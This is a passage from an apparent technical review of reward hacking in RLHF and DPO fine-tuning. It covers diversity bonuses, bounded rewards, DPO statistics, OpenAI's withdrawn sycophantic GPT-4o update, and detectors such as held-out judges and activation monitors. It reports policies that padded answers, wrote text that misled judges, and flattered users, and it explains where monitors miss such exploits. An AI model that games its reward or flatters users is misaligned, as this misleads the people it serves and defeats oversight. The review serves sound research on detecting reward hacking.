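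Their ablation gave the bonus either to all solutions or only to wrong ones. In both cases, test accuracy fell severely and solutions became extremely long, because extra text rarely overlaps with what the other solutions contain. Together, these changes are good evidence of hacking. A length penalty stopped the growth but accuracy remained poor, so the penalty fixed only the visible symptom. They show these results as curves, without a table of figures.

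A 7-billion-parameter model trained with all the safeguards averaged 43.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent for a version of GRPO that makes unlikely tokens easier to reinforce. Greater diversity probably does not explain the gain, because the GRPO model's solutions were more diverse on both of DIVER's measures (0.81 against 0.70 for wording, and 0.58 against 0.48 for formulas).

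A correct solution followed by an unrelated exercise still earns the full bonus, up to the cap, and DIVER has no KL penalty to discourage this. Hu and colleagues didn't count how often this happened. However, a judge model whose criteria included relevance and efficiency ranked DIVER's solutions first or joint first in 76.4 per cent of cases, compared with 31.7 per cent for the next best method. Widespread filler would probably have lowered DIVER's ranking.

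### Multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING multiplies the quality and diversity scores instead of adding them. Li and colleagues chose a product because the two scores have different scales, so a plain sum can favour one over the other, and because a product needs no mixing weight. Their ablation compares the product with a sum of separately normalised scores, much as in MO-GRPO, but doesn't test a plain sum. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of distinct meanings among its responses on NoveltyBench.

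| Training | Win rate | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on quality | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO on quality, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Sum of normalised quality and diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Product, with dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Product, without dividing (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The product beat the normalised sum by only two points, and the sum did slightly better on both parts of another benchmark, ArenaHard. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise in the reward model's scores, and removing that step from GRPO produces more than half of DARLING's win-rate gain over standard GRPO. The diversity term clearly increased the number of distinct meanings, but these results give little reason to prefer a product to a carefully normalised sum, and none of them measures hacking. In the same study, a product that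 used a lexical measure of diversity led to filler on mathematics problems.

Multiplying quality by diversity requires quality scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Adding 1 to both quality scores in the example changes the products from 0.24 and 0.20 to 0.54 and 1.20, so F now gets the higher reward. If two responses both have a quality score of −1, the more diverse one gets the lower reward.

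Multiplying quality by diversity can also favor a wrong answer when a question has only one right answer. Suppose three responses name Paris as the capital of France, each with quality 0.9, and a fourth names Lyon, with quality 0.4. DARLING measures diversity as the share of other responses with a different meaning, which is one third for each Paris response and 1 for Lyon. The reward is then 0.30 for each Paris response and 0.40 for Lyon, so the wrong answer gets the highest reward. An exact answer checker would prevent this by giving Lyon a quality of zero.

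The MoDA researchers' tests of DARLING may show this weakness. When they used it to train a model on a mixture of mostly general instructions, the model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 84.5 to 63.5 per cent. The diversity of its proposed titles and abstracts for future scientific papers rose from 0.155 to 0.541, but their quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. With the chat prompts that Li and colleagues used, GSM8K accuracy fell only to 77.9 per cent and the quality of the proposals only to 4.03. These tests were run by a rival team and don't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the training data.

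### Limiting the gain from extreme scores

Bounded rewards limit how much the policy can gain from a very high score, which is where reward models tend to be least reliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They can average this over several reference responses, though one was enough in their tests. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that a rater prefers the new response to the reference, so they call the method Preference As Reward (PAR). Extending a response's lead over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to its reward. Extending it from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.002.

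The bound also limits how far the optimal policy can drift from the initial policy, because its gain in reward must be at least as large as its KL penalty. PAR's reward averages about 0.5 at the start and can't exceed 1, so the KL divergence can be at most about 0.5/β, or 5 when β = 0.1. An unbounded reward sets no such limit.

Of the four designs, PAR has the most direct evidence on hacking. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and tracked its reward-model score and its win rate against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Without shaping, the win rate collapsed after the reward-model score passed about 6. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, also against the starting model.

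| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR's best checkpoint was no better than unshaped PPO's. PAR therefore helps only developers who stop training too late, by letting them avoid a collapse. Fu and colleagues describe this as a longer window for early stopping and expect hacking to return if training continues long enough.

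Clipping probably failed because its limits move with the running mean, so the ceiling rises as scores rise during training. PAR instead measures every response against a fixed reference. PAR worked for both one and two passes through the data, while rescaling by the running minimum and maximum worked only for one.

With GRPO, Fu and colleagues saw no hacking even without PAR, and PAR improved results only slightly, late in training. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the effect of PAR's bound on the reward. For example, if a group consists of two responses whose rewards exceed the reference reward by 6 and 7, their advantages are −1 and +1 with or without PAR's sigmoid.

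PAR was tested on a single learned score, and applying it to only the quality part of a composite could make an auxiliary term easier to exploit. Suppose two responses have quality scores 3 and 5 points above the reference. PAR shrinks the difference between them from 2 to 0.04, so at α = 0.5, a diversity advantage of just over 0.08 outweighs it. Without PAR, no diversity score between 0 and 1 could make up the difference. The auxiliary term most needs a bound, and DIVER's cap provides one.

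### How reward design compares with filtering pairs

These designs and the gap filter depend on different information, and their costs fall at different points in training.

| Approach | What the designer needs | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A score that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses to each prompt | Scoring several reference responses per prompt |
| Correct-only bonus | A reliable answer checker | About 5% more training time in DIVER |
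| Product | Quality scores with a meaningful zero | In DARLING, training a classifier and comparing the responses in each group |
| Bounded reward | A fixed reference score for each prompt | At least one reference response per prompt |
| Gap filter | Gaps that indicate how reliable a label is | Discarded pairs |

Constrained training needs more information than any of these, since the designer must find a target for every score.

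In reinforcement learning, a reward design can respond to an exploit that appears midway through a run, which a filter applied before offline DPO can't do. Unlike a reward design, though, a filter lets the developer look for problems before training, by reading the filtered pairs and noticing, for example, that nearly every chosen response has the same odd feature.

Developers can also use some of these designs to label preference pairs. A gate would label E as chosen over F. DivPO's threshold and the rule that the chosen response be no worse in quality than the rejected one both work like gates. PAR would change nothing if quality were the only score, because its sigmoid preserves the order of the responses and DPO uses only that order.

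The closest direct comparison is between MoDA and DivPO, both of which the MoDA researchers trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model. MoDA reached 73.2 per cent accuracy on the general benchmarks and a diversity of 0.482 on open-ended prompts, while DivPO reached 66.2 per cent and 0.274. MoDA also used role prompts and sampled new responses throughout training, so the gate may account for only part of the difference. The comparison doesn't measure how often either policy exploited its reward.

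### When the quality score overlooks filler

Suppose the policy adds filler to E, which raises its diversity from 0.30 to 0.90, and the reward model still scores its quality at 0.80. The sum and the gate both raise its reward from 1.10 to 1.70, and the product raises it from 0.24 to 0.72. Capping diversity at 0.50 reduces the padded version's sum to 1.30, which is still higher than the original's 1.10. A gap filter with a threshold of 0.5 on the uncapped sum keeps the pair with the padded version as the preferred response, because the gap is 0.60. Requiring the preferred response to have equal or better quality doesn't remove the pair either, because the quality scores are equal.

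Scoring the whole response helps only if the reward model lowers the padded response's quality score enough for the reward design in use. If filler reduces that score to 0.60, the response passes the gate and receives a reward of 1.50. At 0.45 it fails the gate, but it still scores higher than the original under the sum (1.35) and the product (0.41).

Separate penalties can lower the reward for filler that the quality score misses, but only if the designers anticipated that kind of filler. MoDA's penalties cover length, language and formatting, so they didn't catch the short preambles in the right language that GLM-4-9B learned to produce. Chen and colleagues' safeguard against off-topic text had a similar gap.

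## Which training statistics reveal degenerate optimisation?

No reward design stops every kind of filler, so developers also need statistics that show during a run whether the policy has found some. The first thing to log is the composite reward, split into its components. Consider an invented run with α = 0.5:

| | Start | End | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality q | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.040 |
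| Mean diversity d | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.175 |
| Mean reward R = q + 0.5d | 0.905 | 1.040 | +0.135 |

If a developer plots only R, the run looks healthy because the reward rises by 15 per cent. To see the fall in quality, the developer has to plot q separately, which takes no extra computation because training already produces it.

Training averages are noisy because each batch contains different prompts. Sampling responses to the same few hundred prompts at regular checkpoints removes this source of noise. If the quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference in mean quality between two checkpoints on 500 fixed prompts has a standard error of about 0.003, so a fall of 0.04 is far too large to be chance.

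A fall of 0.04 in average quality could mean that every response got slightly worse, or that one response in ten lost 0.40. An exploit that has just begun to spread would produce the second pattern, so the average quality of the worst tenth of responses is worth logging too. The correlation between q and R within each group of responses is also worth logging, because it may turn negative before average quality falls.

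Plotting q and d separately shows when the policy raises one while lowering the other. It does not reveal filler that the quality score fails to penalise, because d then rises while q stays level, which is the same pattern that useful variety produces. If the policy is exploiting the reward model, q rises as well.

### KL divergence and entropy

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls reward and KL divergence the standard training dashboard and argues that these two curves together don't reveal the decline in quality that the gold-reward experiments found. Only a separate evaluation reveals it, and production teams often skip that evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

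KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether the change is good. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in one response in ten, and training changes the policy only by making it do so every time. The KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3. If training instead gave every response a harmless opening that the reference model uses once in a thousand responses, the divergence would be larger, at log 1,000, or 6.9. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on KL.

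A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee varied responses. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy the usual objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward responses while staying close to the reference model.

A KL limit that worked for one model will not necessarily work for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. At low learning rates, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the middle one overoptimised severely at similar KL values.

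The divergence between successive policies was more informative. It kept growing in runs with an entropy bonus, including some that looked healthy early on. In runs with a KL penalty it stayed bounded, even in those that eventually overoptimised because the penalty was too weak. Growing divergence is therefore a warning sign, but a run can overoptimise without it. The ordinary KL curve is still useful for catching gross failures, since a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model, according to Lambert.

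*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Çağatan and Akgün estimated it from the negative log-probability per token that the policy gave its own responses, and added β times this estimate to the reward. A policy can raise this bonus by writing text to which it assigns low probability, and unlike a KL penalty, the bonus doesn't pull the policy back when it drifts. The bonus shrank over time in stable runs and grew in overoptimised ones.

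Çağatan and Akgün then reversed the sign, so that the reward favoured low entropy. This prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at a learning rate where the original bonus had caused it. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, small weights on the entropy term stalled learning and larger ones again led to overoptimisation, so low entropy does not rule out overoptimisation. The models are old, and each setting had a single run.

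Rising entropy can indicate a drift towards improbable text, and falling entropy can indicate a collapse onto a few templates. A moderate fall is normal, however, because training on even a flawless reward reduces variety. Fluent filler may not change entropy. For example, if a model adds a second school exercise after the first, the addition contains no especially surprising words.

### Statistics computed from the text

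Other statistics each target a particular kind of exploit.

| Statistic | What it computes | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens, and the share of responses cut off at the limit | Padding | Short preambles, and filler that replaces useful content |
| Repetition | Share of repeated n-grams within a response | Loops | New but irrelevant text |
| Shared openings | Share of responses starting with the same few words | Templates | Templates that vary in wording |
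| Relevance | Cosine similarity between prompt and response embeddings | Text on another subject | An unrequested exercise that reuses the prompt's names |
| Text after the answer | Tokens that follow the final answer | Filler after a correct solution | Filler before the answer |
| Unused diversity measure | For example, distinct meanings when training rewards distinct wording | Variety in wording alone | Filler that raises both measures |

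Measuring how much text follows the final answer would have caught both exploits that Chen and colleagues found in DQO, but it works only for tasks with an identifiable final answer. A relevance check can also be too crude to help. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a system for training tool-using models, caps a judge's score at 0.2 if a response shares no vocabulary with the documents it should draw on, so a response can avoid the cap by sharing a single word.

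For a composite reward, the most relevant statistic is a diversity measure that the reward doesn't use, such as the number of different answers among ten responses to a prompt. In the invented run, d rises from 0.25 to 0.60. If there are four different answers at both the start and the end of the run, the policy has raised d by varying something other than its answers. Removing any text around the answers before comparing them prevents filler from raising the count too.

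Wang and colleagues compare tracking such features one by one to whack-a-mole, because each statistic detects only an exploit someone has already thought of. A statistic also stops being informative once it becomes part of the reward, as length did when Hu and colleagues penalised it in DIVER.

### A reward model that plays no part in training

A held-out reward model scores the policy's responses without influencing its updates, so it can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* split its preference data in half and trained one reward model for optimisation and another for testing. According to Lambert, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second at about 150,000 training samples. The point where the two scores diverge suggests when to stop training. But both models learned from the same preference dataset, so this check can't reveal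 a bias that runs through all of it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a newer version of this approach. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the data for smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Those judges then gave rewards from 0 to 9 to train three policies with GRPO, while gpt-oss-120b scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

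When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum reward. By the end, scores from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed severe reward hacking in every policy. Larger training judges delayed the decline in the held-out scores, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Comparing training rewards with gpt-oss-120b's scores failed to reveal reward hacking when the training judges reasoned before scoring. Both rose, the latter slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read over 100 outputs from one policy and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled judges into giving it high scores. GPT-4.1, which had no role in training, also overrated this 8-billion-parameter policy, giving it 89.6 per cent on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 85.2 for Gemini 2.5.

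The reasoning judges had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably inherited some of its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the hacking showed up in gpt-oss-120b's scores again. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally either way (85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without, where 100 is perfect agreement). A developer therefore can't tell from agreement scores whether a held-out judge will catch an exploit. Choosing one with a different origin from the training judge helps, though the GPT-4.1 result shows that this isn't always enough. A sudden jump in the held-out score is a reason to read the outputs.

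### Reviewing responses together

Scoring responses one at a time can't reveal that they all begin the same way. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) therefore used GPT-4o to assess whole batches of responses. GPT-4o described the patterns in each batch and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for odd tokens, such as strange punctuation or nonsense, and one for repeated style. Llama models showed only mild patterns, such as opening with "Certainly". Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) opened with "Unfortunately" and continued with a stock phrase. Many of these responses were truthful, so checking each one's accuracy would not have revealed the pattern.

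The overall score in that study is the average of the templating and odd-token scores. A batch with extreme templating (0.9) and no odd tokens (0) would score only 0.45, so developers should log the two scores separately.

Wang and colleagues describe similar evidence from AI agents. A judge that compared a cluster of normal and hacked runs found subtle exploits that it missed when judging each run alone. Comparison should also help in preference-based fine-tuning, where templates and stock phrases are easiest to spot by comparing responses side by side.

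Batch review is practical at checkpoints but not on every training response. *AgentTune* recommends judges mainly for held-out evaluation, because calling one for each response adds a large delay for a small gain. It also picks the judge's prompt at random from several, so that a policy can't adapt to one wording.

People still have to check the automated scorers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a high reward-model score is not enough and calls for held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Reading a random sample of responses can reveal a common exploit. If the exploit appears in 5 per cent of responses, a reader of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 1 per cent, the chance is about 40 per cent. Measuring a gradual decline requires rating many more responses. Even 200 blind comparisons with an earlier checkpoint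 give a win rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect a small loss. Raters can also like the exploit, as users did in the GPT-4o case below.

### What DPO's own statistics show

DPO runs produce four more statistics, computed from the preference pairs. The *chosen reward* is the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, and the *rejected reward* is the same average for the rejected responses. The *gap* is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward, and *pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

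The chosen response can become less likely even when a growing gap and high accuracy suggest success. Suppose that β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability falls from −50 to −62, and the rejected one's falls from −55 to −105. The chosen reward is then −1.2, the rejected reward is −5.0 and the gap is 3.8. The policy ranks the pair correctly and its loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02, but it is about 160,000 times less likely than before to produce the chosen response.

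*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this likelihood displacement in real training of a 410-million-parameter model. The lost probability must go to other responses, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that these can be unlike anything in the dataset. Because all four statistics describe only responses in the dataset, a developer has to sample from the policy to see where the probability went. The developer can then apply every output-level check above to DPO as well.

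Some fall in the chosen reward is hard to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. The argument is exact for typical samples from the reference model, whose average log ratio is

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model can't be positive. So if the reference model generates both responses in a pair independently, and the policy hasn't trained on those pairs, the chosen and rejected rewards must add up to zero or less on average. The chosen responses aren't a typical sample, because someone selected them, so their average reward can be positive as long as the average rejected reward is at least as far below zero.

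Chosen responses that become less likely early in DPO training may also keep becoming less likely. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass through the data fell further in each of the next three, compared with 4.21 per cent under the paper's modified loss. If this holds elsewhere, the first pass already shows which chosen responses DPO will suppress. Some of these falls may be corrections rather than harm, because by the theorem of Kim and colleagues, a DPO step lowers a response's probability when the policy overestimates how often that response would win a comparison.

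### A study of 16 DPO configurations

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared these statistics with task performance. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as a customer-service agent, doing tasks such as looking up records and making bookings. Tang found the point where successful and failed attempts at the same task diverged, then labelled the successful attempt's next action as chosen and the failed one's as rejected, producing 161 pairs.

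Tang trained 16 configurations, varying β, the learning rate and the number of steps, and evaluated them on 375 tasks. The paper gives full statistics for three configurations.

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Gap | Pair accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking tasks collapsed |
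| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Airline and retail tasks collapsed |

A developer who picked the checkpoint with the widest gap or the highest pair accuracy would have deployed the model in the last row. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a good checkpoint. The first two rows differ only by 50 training steps, over which the gap widened by 1.1 and the chosen reward turned negative, while the score on banking tasks fell to 0.01.

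The sign of the chosen reward is easier to interpret than its size because it doesn't depend on β. Tang defines the reward without the factor β. Under that definition, −1.16 means that chosen responses became about a third as likely as before, in geometric average. If the logged values do include β, as the implicit reward usually does, chosen responses became more than 2,000 times less likely.

Tang's study is weak support for a general rule. The best configuration's chosen reward was barely above zero, so the study doesn't establish zero as the right cut-off. Tang tested one model and reported no error bars, and the preference pairs came from the same tasks used to evaluate the checkpoints. The best configuration raised the average task score only slightly, from 0.338 before DPO to 0.355, and choosing it from 16 makes that gain look larger than it is.

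The failures were also cases of forgetting, where the model lost abilities it had before, and the labels came from real task success. When the labels come from a composite score instead, a positive chosen reward can indicate a failure. If the label prefers the diverse but worse response B to A, a positive reward for B means that the policy has learned the mistake. A developer can use the statistic to detect that DPO is suppressing the chosen responses, but not to judge whether those responses should have been chosen.

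### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert gives an example in which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

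OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

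Before the release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

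The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

Most of the statistics above would probably not have revealed this. Flattery is fluent and relevant, needn't be long or repetitive, and may add little to the KL divergence. Component curves could have revealed it if the score from user ratings rose while the primary score stalled or fell. OpenAI's posts don't include these curves, so nobody outside the company can check whether that happened.

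The user trial failed because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. Although the trial used real people and new conversations, it wasn't independent of the reward, so a model trained to earn approval would do well. A direct test of sycophancy would have been more informative, such as asking the same question twice with the user stating opposite opinions and checking whether the answer changes.

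The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they couldn't quantify it. OpenAI's main response was to commit to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, giving hands-on testing more weight, and considering an opt-in test phase for some releases. In training, it planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback.

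This case is closely relevant because OpenAI added a term to a composite reward and got a worse model. However, the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which doesn't separate the effect of the new term from that of the other changes.

### A monitoring schedule

The following schedule combines the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The numbers are starting points for developers to adjust to the cost of a run.

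| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before training | Noise in every statistic, from repeated samples of the starting model on 500 fixed prompts |
| Every step | Mean and spread of q and d, correlation of q with R within groups, KL from the reference model and from the previous policy, entropy, length, repetition |
| About 20 times per run | On the fixed prompts: q, d, a held-out reward model, an unused diversity measure, text after the answer, and an LLM judge's review of 100 responses together |
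| About 5 times per run, and after any warning | People read 50 random responses and make 200 blind comparisons with an earlier checkpoint |
| For DPO, at each checkpoint | Chosen and rejected rewards on pairs not used in training, the share of chosen responses that became less likely, and all the checks on sampled responses |

The checks need to continue throughout the run, because the start of hacking is hard to predict, even from earlier runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the step at which hacking became dominant in coding tasks varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs. The initial rate of hacking didn't determine when this happened.

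The stopping rules use the last checkpoint that human readers approved as the baseline.

- Stop and return to the baseline if q or the held-out score is more than two standard errors below it at two checkpoints in a row while R is still rising.
- Pause and read responses if d rises but the unused diversity measure doesn't, or if any score jumps suddenly, including a held-out one.
- Treat unusual KL, entropy, length or repetition as a reason to read responses, and stop only if the reading confirms a problem.
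- In DPO, don't choose a checkpoint for its gap or pair accuracy. If the chosen reward turns negative, compare sampled responses with those from an earlier checkpoint before continuing.
- If readers object to a change in behaviour, don't release the model until someone has explained it, however good the scores are.

Requiring a statistic to cross its limit at two checkpoints in a row reduces false alarms. With ten statistics and 20 checkpoints, a healthy run would cross a two-standard-error limit about five times by chance. If the errors are independent, only about one healthy run in ten would have a statistic that crosses its limit twice in a row.

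As Wang and colleagues warn, a measure used repeatedly to decide when to stop training also becomes a target, although it is optimised less strongly than the training reward. If a developer tested 20 equally good checkpoints on 200 comparisons each and picked the one with the highest win rate, that win rate would overstate the checkpoint's quality by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The final evaluation should therefore use new prompts, along with raters and a judge that were not involved in choosing the checkpoint.

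## What do tests of the reward model and of internal activations add, and how reliable are they?

Output statistics and batch reviews by a judge model use the text that the policy writes. Other detectors use the reward model's internal representation of a response, the change in the reward model's score after the response is edited, or the policy's internal activations as it writes. These detectors can find exploits that barely affect length or repetition. But researchers have mostly tested them where hacks were common or easy to label. A detector that does well in such a test can still be wrong about most of the responses it flags early in a real run, when hacks may still be rare.

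### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model first turns a response into a vector of numbers and then turns the vector into a score. The vector usually holds a lot of information that has nothing to do with preferences. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model with an *information bottleneck*, which compresses the vector s by maximising

I(s; label) − β · I(s; response | label)

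I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another, and β here sets the compression strength. The first term keeps whatever helps predict which response a rater chose, and the second penalises everything else. In practice, the training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus β times a KL divergence that pulls the distribution of s towards a standard normal distribution.

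The researchers then asked GPT-4 to pick out overoptimised responses from a trained policy. It looked for excessive caution, departures from the user's request, and large amounts of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses it picked lay far from the initial model's responses in the compressed space. The *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI) measures this in three steps:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters of similar vectors and find the centre of each cluster.
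2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest response from the initial model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

Suppose that 90 of 100 responses form a cluster 0.5 away from the initial model's nearest response, and the other 10 form a cluster 8 away. The index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125, of which 80 comes from the small cluster. If all 100 responses were in the first cluster, the index would be 50. Because the index is a sum, it also doubles when the number of responses doubles, so checkpoints are comparable only if the same number of responses is sampled from each.

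In a run that optimised an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. CSI stayed low when InfoRM supplied the reward. The jump coincided with the appearance of outliers, which the index measures, so the jump alone doesn't establish that quality fell then.

The detector can monitor a run that uses a different reward model, but the developer has to train a bottleneck model to do the monitoring. In reward models without the bottleneck, outliers were only weakly related to overoptimisation. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index has some delay and requires running the model on test prompts.

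*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clusters with a test of each response. It measures each response's *Mahalanobis distance* from the initial model's responses, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where those responses vary little. A shift of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.5, and as 1 where it is 2. If the initial responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a cut-off such as 0.01.

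With that cut-off, MOP should be about 1 per cent before training, because one ordinary response in a hundred falls below it by chance. If the vectors aren't normally distributed, the starting MOP could be quite different, so a developer should measure it on initial responses that weren't used to fit the distribution.

Across all four models (of 7 or 8 billion parameters) and 15 datasets in the 2025 study, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the others. This is the most relevant evidence for any of the detectors here, because the policies went through ordinary RLHF with learned reward models. Its main weakness is that GPT-4 looked for known kinds of hacking, so the study can't show whether the distance also detects kinds that GPT-4 wouldn't recognise.

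A diversity term rewards unusual responses, so even useful variety may move responses away from the initial ones and raise MOP. The bottleneck could prevent this by discarding differences that raters didn't care about. But if the preference data has no comparisons between answers with and without filler, the bottleneck may discard the filler too, and the distance would stay small.

### Editing a response and scoring it again

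A developer can find out which feature of a response raised its reward by changing one feature and scoring the response again. Distance from the initial model doesn't show this. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma) uses controlled edits to separate reward gains due to content from those due to exploitable features such as format. The paper also audits the edits, because a lower score is weak evidence of gaming if the edit changed what the response says.

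Take the invented run from the previous section, and suppose that the developer deletes everything except the answer from each response and scores the responses again:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R for the full responses | 0.905 | 1.040 | +0.135 |
| R for the answers alone | 0.900 | 0.885 | −0.015 |

The whole gain came from the deleted text. The developer still has to read some of that text, because it could be a useful explanation. The developer also has to edit every response in a group before recalculating d, because if only one response loses its padding, it will differ from the rest and its diversity score may rise.

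The MoDA researchers did a simple version of this when they deleted GLM-4-9B's preambles, but somebody first had to notice the preambles.

The same edits can test preference pairs before DPO. In the earlier example, where the reward model adds one point for headings, removing the headings would reverse every wrong label in the unfiltered pairs. It would reverse no labels in the pairs that passed the gap filter, because those labels were already right, but it would still reduce the reward gap by one point in nearly all of those pairs. The developer should therefore record the change in the gap as well as the number of reversed labels.

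Akter and colleagues tested the detector on 2,156 expert-annotated episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments. They report a *precision* of 78.4 per cent (the share of flagged episodes that are really hacks) and a *recall* of 81.7 per cent (the share of hacks that the detector flags). These figures do not include the four language-model tasks on which they also tested the method.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports exactly the same precision and recall on the same number of annotated episodes for a different design, which is a reason for caution about what the figures measure. That design combined six detectors for Atari games, simulated robots and similar tasks. One detector compared the proxy reward with the true reward, and another tracked the correlation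 between them, but a developer who trains on preferences has no true reward. Until someone replicates the result for controlled edits alone, the figures are weak evidence for using stress tests in preference-based fine-tuning.

*EST-PRM* (2026) applies the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It keeps the final answer correct and varies the structure of the reasoning, so a change in score must come from the structure. The test is easier to run when the final answer can be checked than on an essay, where someone has to judge whether two versions are equally good.

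### Monitors that read the policy's activations

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes at each layer for every token. If they differ when a policy exploits its reward, a classifier can learn the difference and raise an alarm while the response is still being written. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for a Qwen, a Llama and a Falcon model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They proceeded as follows:

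1. They fine-tuned two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for each model. One learned from ordinary instructions and the other from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit how a task is scored.
2. They recorded activations from both versions and trained a sparse autoencoder at each monitored layer. This network describes an activation vector with a small number of active features.
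3. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict from these features which adapter had produced a token.
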